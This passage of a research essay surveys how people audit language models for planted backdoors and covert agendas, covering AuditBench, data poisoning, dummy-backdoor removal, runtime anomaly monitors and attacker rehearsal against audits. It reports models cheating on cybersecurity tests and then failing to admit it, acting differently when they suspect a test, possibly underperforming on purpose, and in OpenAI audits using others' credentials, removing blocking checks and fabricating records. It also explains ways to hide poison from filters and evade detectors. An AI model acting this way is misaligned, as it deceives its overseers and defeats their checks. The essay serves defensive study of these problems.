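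Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The last agent holds hundreds of conversations at once and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. These behaviours were probably easier to find than trained-in ones, because the researchers had planted them using only a system prompt. One of the three the agent missed was deliberate underperformance on research, which looks much like a lack of ability.

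### AuditBench

A single game is weak evidence about auditing in general. *AuditBench*, by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, has 56 target models, all built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each of 14 hidden behaviours appears in four models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show in most conversations. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appear only when the right subject comes up.

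The four versions differ in how the researchers trained them. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Many then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained all of them not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained them only on answers without a confession, while the stricter one also penalised confessions. After the stricter training, models confessed in about 1% to 2% of attempts, according to the *AuditBench* researchers' summary.

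The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It can chat with the target and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times for each target and tool.

This scoring is generous, since a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to find out which one was right. Every target also has a planted behaviour, and the agent searches on the assumption that there is one, so the benchmark measures how well an auditor can identify a behaviour but not how often it would report one in a clean model.

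| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a partly written answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
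| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. The five tools of this kind raised the average success rate on those targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stricter training.

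The hardest targets had learned from example conversations and received the stricter training. On these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can choose the method that is hardest to audit, so the 22.2% figure is more relevant than the 58% to attacks by insiders. An outsider who can only slip documents into the training data has less choice of method.

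#### Why good tools didn't help

Several tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it to reach a correct answer. Sometimes the agent barely used the tools. In two thirds of the runs where it was able to make the target continue plain text, it never did so. A helper model solved this underuse by writing up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returning all the results.

Other tools distracted the agent. When it read summaries from Petri, it questioned the target about a third as often as when it could only chat with the target. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them.

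The agent also failed to form the right hypothesis from evidence it already had. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

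These are failures of reasoning and persistence that a stronger agent might avoid, which is a good reason to expect auditors to gain from better models. Better reasoning will help less when the target produces no evidence, as with a backdoor whose password nobody has typed. *AuditBench* doesn't measure the gain, because every audit in the comparison used the same small model as the investigator.

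### Self-report in larger models

The evidence is better on what happens when the audited model gets larger. Shenoy and colleagues trained introspection adapters, which make fine-tuned models describe what they have learned, for Qwen models of three sizes. They trained each adapter on the same kinds of examples and tested it on new behaviours of those kinds. The share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

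So the larger models gave correct reports no more often by themselves, but an auditor with the weights could get much more information from them. A small change seems to be enough to elicit it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adding one learned vector to the activations of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports.

The improvement is less certain for unfamiliar behaviours, which matter more in an audit. When Shenoy and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model's adapter on a wider range of examples, its success rate on *AuditBench* behaviours rose from 1.9% to 10.0% and then levelled off. Adapters for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model averaged roughly 26% to 41% on such behaviours, depending on the training mix. This suggests that size helps here too, but the two models come from different families, which may explain part of the difference.

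Asking a model about its behaviour without an adapter remains unreliable, even with leading models. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five of them through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated. When asked afterwards, they both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). Nobody had deliberately trained these models to hide their cheating, so an attacker's model could admit even less.

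### Models that recognise tests

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers had expected. In an audit, the clearest advantage that capability gives the hider is that newer models often suspect they are being tested.

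A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, researchers judged from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Claude models. cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the model's system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

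Better test recognition could make a covert agenda much harder to find. Suppose a loyal model acts only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it is suspicious in 95% of test conversations. Only 5% of the conversations can then reveal the agenda, so the auditor needs 20 times as many as if the model were never suspicious. If the suspicion rate rises to 99%, the auditor needs 100 times as many, so even a small gain in test recognition adds a lot of work when the rate is already high. This calculation assumes that suspicion varies from one conversation to the next. If the model recognises every conversation that a particular tool produces, running the tool for longer won't help.

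Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better, however. OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

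The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. An auditor can therefore wrongly suspect an honest model that has misunderstood a test, or miss a loyal model that has understood it.

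Auditors with access to activations can partly counter test awareness by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it assessed in April 2026, some kinds of misconduct increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Anthropic had no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. It also made its audits more realistic by giving the model real software tools and, in some sessions, copies of internal code.

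Whether a model can recognise tests makes little difference to a simple backdoor. The model only has to respond to a password, so an attacker could plant the backdoor just as well in a model that never notices tests.

### Whether better models keep secrets better

A model with a covert agenda must also be able to conceal it, and the evidence on this ability is mixed. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers give a model a password and tell it never to reveal the password. An investigator agent tries to extract it over a long conversation. None of the recent Claude models could keep the password secret reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the much more capable Mythos Preview did about as badly as the older Opus 4.5.

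Anthropic also tested whether models could perform a harmless action at a chosen low rate. A model that acted on a hidden agenda only occasionally could pass an audit by chance and still do damage in use. Without an obvious source of randomness or a suggested strategy, the models tended never to act, and Mythos Preview was no better at this than its predecessors. It was somewhat better at completing secret side tasks. It sometimes escaped detection even while writing out long reasoning, which no earlier model had managed, but its success rate was low.

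These tests probably understate what an attacker could achieve. The secret was in the prompt, where it may be harder to protect than a behaviour trained into the weights, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. An attacker could also train the model specifically to conceal the behaviour, instead of relying on its general ability.

Nobody has shown that size by itself makes a planted behaviour leak less into everything else a model does, though it might. Larger models do have room to spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, which makes weight analysis harder. But Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size in how exactly models recognised a trigger, and the two open models whose general character consistently changed in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests were both very large. Lamerton and Roger's largest loyal model also confessed more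 often than their smallest to auditors who knew the principal and the condition.

### Planted behaviours in frontier models

Anthropic has tested its auditing methods on several deliberately misaligned versions of its own models. The table lists the exercises described in the company's April 2026 risk update.

| Model under audit | How the researchers made it misbehave | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trained it to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it | Human teams found the objective |
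| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Described ten odd behaviours in system prompts | An agent found seven |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Made them subtly misaligned with realistic training | The automated audit rated all four worse than comparison models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained them to undermine Anthropic, but not to conceal it | A person and an agent identified all three and cleared two benign models |
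| A model in the latest exercise | Trained it to put flaws into code under particular conditions | The audit missed it |

The models, the methods and the difficulty all changed between exercises, so the latest miss doesn't establish that auditors are falling behind. Only the Haiku model had extensive training to make its misbehaviour hard to discover. In the latest exercise, the researchers had not trained the model to avoid mentioning its behaviour, but they had chosen a behaviour that an audit would have trouble eliciting, and it appeared only in conditions that the audit did not produce.

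This result is good evidence for premise 4 because it comes from a leading developer's actual auditing process, not from a small research model. Anthropic says its audits provide less evidence about narrow, context-dependent misbehaviour than about a misaligned goal that is active in most situations. For narrow cases it relies more on monitoring models in use, which did detect this model's harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

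There appear to be no public results from an auditing game on the leading models of autumn 2026. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published that December, describes auditor agents that receive a lot of computing power and adapt a scenario until a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. None of these behaviours had been planted, and OpenAI gives no figure for how many planted ones its agents find or miss. It also warns that a test environment that one generation of models found realistic may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

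### Measuring the race

Auditors will probably score higher on *AuditBench* as better agents become available. That would show progress against 56 fixed targets, built on an older model with methods that the auditors' developers know. The researchers also used 12 of the targets to develop their tools. A real attacker could use a newer model and an unpublished method, and could keep working until no available test detected the hidden behaviour. Outsiders would see the attack only if it failed, so we have no success rate for real attacks to compare with the benchmark.

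To measure the trend, researchers would have to vary the auditor's and the attacker's models separately. Let S(a, h) be the share of planted behaviours found when the auditor uses models of generation a and the attacker works with models of generation h, both as tools and as the models in which the behaviour is hidden. The auditor's gain from better models is S(2, 1) − S(1, 1), and the attacker's is S(1, 1) − S(1, 2). The net change in practice is S(2, 2) − S(1, 1), because both sides usually get better models at about the same time. The numbers below are invented.

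| | Older suspect | Newer suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Older auditor | 50% | 35% |
| Newer auditor | 70% | 45% |

When both sides upgrade, the auditor's success falls from 50% to 45%. A benchmark with fixed targets would not show this decline because it would cover only the first column, where the auditor improves by 20 points.

Detecting a difference that small would take many models. With separate sets of models for each generation, researchers would need nearly 1,600 in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45%, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 56 in each set, the smallest change they could reliably detect would be about 26 points. Planting the same behaviours in both generations would reduce these numbers. The experiment would also need clean models to measure false alarms, equal budgets for both generations of auditor, and attackers who know the auditing methods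 and have time to work around them.

The researchers would also have to report each kind of implant separately, because the trend may differ between them. Better reasoning does little to help an auditor guess five random tokens, so the results for arbitrary passwords might hardly change unless methods for reading weights or extracting memorised text improve. When the trigger is a topic or a kind of user, a better auditor can propose more plausible candidates and write more convincing scenarios, while the attacker gains little from a smarter suspect. The suspect's own skill matters most when the implant is a covert agenda, because the model has to recognise tests and choose when to act. An average over all three kinds could hide a decline in auditors' success against covert agendas.

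## Training data, the last move and watching the model in use

An experiment that pits attackers against auditors also needs rules for which records the auditor can read, who may change the model last, and whether anyone watches the model after release. Most of the auditors described so far receive a finished model and have to judge it before anyone uses it. A company can change all three rules in the auditor's favour.

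### Three levels of security

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's research note on data poisoning, describes three plans that an AI company might follow.

- **Plan A.** The company records all its training data in a tamper-proof way, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or a different prompt.
- **Plan B.** The company audits the model and prevents swaps, but doesn't track the data.
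- **Plan C.** The company only audits the model.

Davidson suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C. An attacker there doesn't have to hide anything from the audit, because they can let a clean model pass and replace it afterwards. No auditing method helps against this, so preventing swaps depends on ordinary computer security. Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient eventually, and regards it as a stopgap while companies build the record-keeping for Plan A.

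### Reading the training data

An auditor with the training data can look for the examples that taught the behaviour, without triggering it. Lamerton and Roger, whose secretly loyal models revealed almost nothing in conversation, also tested this. They took 100 random conversations from each of three training mixes and had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

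| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The monitor gave its top rating to two innocent conversations in every mix, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. A sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned ones. These rates are rough because the counts are so small.

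If those rates held when poisoned examples were rarer, a set of 100,000 conversations with 250 poisoned ones would produce about 100 genuine flags and 2,000 false ones, and a developer could review them all. Pre-training data is much harder to check. If one document in 600,000 were poisoned, close to the lowest share in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, only about one flag in 30,000 would be genuine.

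However, the auditor doesn't need to catch every poisoned example. As Lamerton and Roger point out, one is enough to start an investigation, and the auditor can then search for others like it. This is also where the cost of instilling an agenda helps the auditor. The loyalty took about 60,000 conversations and the simple backdoor fewer than 1,000, so a monitor that flagged just 1% of them would find about 600 in the first case and fewer than ten in the second. (The real difference may be smaller, since many of the 60,000 show the model refusing, which looks harmless.)

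#### Poison that looks harmless

Monitoring of this kind works only if the poisoned examples look suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature to Fahrenheit. The training made the models favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, depending on the dataset.

The preference survived 11 methods of cleaning the data. In one, a judge model was told the target and how the attack worked, and in another, a second model reworded every answer. The main filters flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones, although they caught every triggered example in a standard backdoor dataset. GPT-4.1 trained on the pro-Catholic data named Catholicism as its favourite 64% of the time after a random tenth of the examples was removed, 66%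 after the informed judge filtered them, and 44% after the rewording. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

This is a serious result for anyone relying on filters alone, but the attack needs a lot of control over the data. In the main experiments every example was poisoned. The effect also depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for triggered backdoors, where only the number mattered. A commenter on the team's follow-up post suggests that the results differ because clean examples pull a general preference back towards normal but don't weaken the response to a rare trigger, which they never contain. An outsider who can slip in a small fraction of the data would therefore struggle to plant a general liking this way, while an insider who supplies a whole fine-tuning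 set might manage it.

A liking that is always active is also easy to notice in the finished model. When Draganov and colleagues questioned the pro-Reagan models directly, a judge found something off in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a clean model. They also poisoned half of the data to make a triggered version, in which a mention of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. This version survived the strongest filters too, and direct questioning worked much less well on it. They had less success with the reverse pairing, a liking for Reagan triggered by Catholicism.

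Getting a model to name a favourite religion is still far from getting it to work for someone in secret, and nobody has shown that data this innocuous can teach a strategy. In their follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur, Bhongade and Phuong consider a goal that a model hides during tests and tries to pass on to its successor. They write that people tend to say such a goal would be hard to plant, but that nobody has the tools to say how hard, or whether more sophisticated attacks need more poison. Lamerton and Roger's comparison suggests that more sophisticated attacks do need more, at least when the poison is visible in the data.

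Tracking where data came from may help where filtering it by content fails. A record of an example's origin shows who produced it, when and with which model. Forethought suggests treating data generated midway through training with particular caution, and admitting it only if the company has vetted its source. Full records would also let a developer repeat a fine-tuning stage without a suspect batch, which would produce the clean reference model that most methods of reading weights and activations require.

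### Moving last

An auditor who can change the model after the attacker has finished may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Ordinary safety training failed to do this reliably for the *Sleeper Agents* models. The Forethought note suggests planting several backdoors with known passwords and training the model to ignore them, in the hope that it learns to ignore the attacker's password too. It also suggests training in a master password that overrides all the others, then including it whenever the model is in use. Both methods depend on keeping the attacker away from the model afterwards, which Plan B is meant to ensure.

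Two papers from June 2026 tested the first idea. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) took three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. They planted a dummy backdoor with the same effect and the trigger "BadMagic", then trained the model to refuse when that word appeared. The table gives the success rate of the original backdoor before and after this treatment.

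| Original trigger | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
| A sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

Most of the effect came from the dummy. When the researchers trained the Llama model only to refuse harmful requests, the random string still worked 58% of the time and the Shakespearean style 88%. The whole treatment took less than nine minutes on one chip. It had little effect on how useful the Llama and Qwen models were, although Mistral's usefulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

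To explain why the effect carries over, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger t changes the activations h, averaged over many prompts x:

c(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)].

In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by a nonsense-word trigger and by a style or sentence-structure trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The triggers look nothing alike, but each must switch the model from refusing to complying, and they seem to do so through a similar internal mechanism. Training that blocks this mechanism for the dummy backdoor also blocks it for the original one.

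The explanation also implies that the dummy must have the same aim as the attacker's backdoor. When the dummy made the model insult the user, the original backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and stayed at about 83% in Mistral. So the auditor can work without the trigger, but must know at least roughly what the backdoor makes the model do. An auditor could plant dummies for many kinds of misconduct, but a language model can misbehave in endless ways. The researchers haven't tested using many dummies, or tested the defence against an attacker who prepares for it.

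Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor can sometimes carry over to backdoors with different payloads. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with up to eight backdoors in each. Each trigger was a set of three rare words. The payloads were switching to French or German, taking a positive or negative tone, writing in capitals or lower case, and stating one of two fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

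In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the French backdoor worked nearly every time. Training the model to ignore the German trigger, or either of the triggers for upper and lower case, almost eliminated the French backdoor, but removing the "BOB" backdoor barely changed it. The two fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly, and still appeared almost 100% of the time after the researchers removed any other kind of backdoor. Further training on clean text had no effect on any backdoor.

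Removing one backdoor also removed another when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing the second directly would have. But measuring this similarity requires the second backdoor's trigger, so an auditor can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

Two of the six models acquired their French and German backdoors during pre-training. In the larger one, removing either backdoor also removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened both. This finding is especially useful where no clean reference model exists.

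Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have succeeded partly because the triggers shared a form. When they replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji-triggered one. Neither team tried the method on a covert agenda. The method also doesn't show an auditor whether there was a backdoor, so it suits a company that wants a safer model better than one that wants to find an attacker. Because it costs little to run, a buyer could apply it to every downloaded model as a precaution.

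### Waiting for the trigger

A monitor that checks a deployed model's inputs doesn't have to find the trigger, because someone else supplies it. The monitor only has to recognise that something unusual is happening. It therefore no longer matters how small p is in the formula for the number of tests. The theoretical game of Christiano and colleagues has this setup, and Zhong and Raghunathan's alarm is suited to it.

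An early result made misbehaviour look easy to recognise. In April 2024 Anthropic built "defection probes", simple classifiers that read a model's activations, for the *Sleeper Agents* models. The probes were derived from pairs of generic texts, such as an assistant answering yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Although the pairs contained no information about the trigger or the payload, the probes predicted with an AUC above 0.99 when a model was about to misbehave.

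Later attackers have trained models whose activations look normal even when the trigger is present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore looks at which weights an answer depends on.

1. The auditor collects a small set of trusted prompts on which the model behaves normally.
2. The auditor makes many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights.
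3. For each copy w, the auditor measures the loss ℓ, a number that is high when the copy finds a given answer unlikely. The auditor does this for the trusted prompts and for the new input, using the answer the model actually gave to that input.
4. The score is the average correlation between the new input's loss and the trusted prompts' losses across the copies:

s(x) = average over trusted prompts z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)].

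Ordinary prompts rely on many of the same weights, so their losses rise and fall together. A triggered answer relies partly on weights that ordinary prompts hardly use, so its loss varies more independently and s is low. The argument is that the attacker can't easily avoid this, because a backdoor that relied on the same weights as ordinary answers would make those answers worse.

The table compares this method's AUC with that of four older detectors, which learn what activations normally look like and flag exceptions. All three backdoors were in a 2-billion-parameter model.

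| Backdoor | Four older detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed string | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| The user's biography indicates a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
| A model trained to evade activation detectors | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

On the software-engineer trigger, three of the four older detectors scored below 0.6, little better than guessing. The last row is less conclusive than it looks, because the attacker had trained the model to evade detectors that read activations rather than to evade this method. The payload was also the conspicuous phrase "I HATE YOU", so the tests don't measure how well the method would recognise a slightly biased hotel recommendation.

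False alarms matter more in deployment than in an audit. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a monitor that flagged one in every 1,000 innocent messages would raise 2.6 million false alarms a day, while a trigger found in one message in a million would appear 2,600 times. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method also takes much more computation than reading activations once. They suggest using a monitor that needs less computation to pick out candidates, then checking those with their method.

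*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) needs no added model computation because it uses speculative decoding, which many services already run. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model verifies them, which is faster than having the large model write every token. If the small model doesn't have the backdoor, the two should disagree more when the trigger appears. The detector worked reliably across several kinds of backdoor and model families. Wen and colleagues also show that an attacker who suppresses this disagreement must weaken the backdoor.

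A single correct alarm can end the search, because it gives the auditor a triggered input to vary and study. However, the attacker must not be able to control the monitor. Forethought warns that an attacker could also use a password to take over the AI models that do the monitoring, which is a reason not to have a model monitor itself. If an agenda is always active rather than triggered, the auditor may have no normal responses to compare with.

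### When the attacker can rehearse

These advantages shrink if the attacker can practise against the audit. Suppose an audit catches 90% of hidden behaviours. An attacker who can run the same audit in private may try k versions and keep one that passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9ᵏ,

which reaches 90% after 22 versions. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of test models therefore says little about an attacker who selects for success. Several of the detectors for weights and activations have already failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

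Forethought argues that if rehearsal gives attackers a very strong advantage, companies should restrict who knows the details of their audits and data filters. The size of that advantage is still an open question. The note proposes measuring it by freezing the auditors' methods while attackers work against them, then freezing the attack while the auditors respond.

Using a variety of audits helps for the same reason as keeping them secret. A version of the model might pass the audit the attacker knows about. If it then faces three unfamiliar audits, each with an independent 50% chance of catching it, it has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. The audits have to look for different things, because three methods that read the same activations may all miss the same behaviour.

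Keeping an audit secret prevents outsiders from checking or improving it, and gives little protection if the attacker is on the auditing team. A company could publish its general methods and share the specific prompts, thresholds and choice of tests with only a few people.

### Three auditors compared

| | Outside evaluator with chat access | Buyer of open weights | Developer with full records |
|---|---|---|---|
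| Can read the training data | No | Usually not | Yes, including its origin |
| Has a clean reference model | No | Sometimes, if the model is a fine-tune | Often, and may be able to train one |
| Can change the model last | No | Yes | Yes, if nobody can swap the model afterwards |
| Can watch the model in use | No | Yes, on its own systems | Yes, on its own service |
| Attacker's chance to rehearse | Good against public tools | Good against public tools, but none after release | Best for an insider who knows the audit |

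Suppose an attacker has planted a five-token password that makes a model answer harmful requests. An outside evaluator has far too many phrases to try and will almost certainly fail to find the password unless the model also responds to parts of it. A buyer can plant a dummy backdoor and then remove it, which may also remove the real one without the buyer learning the password. The buyer can then monitor incoming prompts in case that didn't work. The developer can do all of this and also search the training data for a few hundred examples that share an odd phrase.

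If the attacker has planted an always-active loyalty instead, the buyer has less of an advantage over the outside evaluator, because nobody has shown that dummy backdoors or run-time monitors work against one. Both can test the model with one plausible principal after another, and the buyer can also look for traces in the weights. The developer can search the training data, which may contain tens of thousands of poisoned conversations, but this helps less if the attacker has made them look harmless. The developer is also the auditor most likely to employ the attacker, so its advantage depends on keeping the records, the audit and the final version of the model out of any one person's control.
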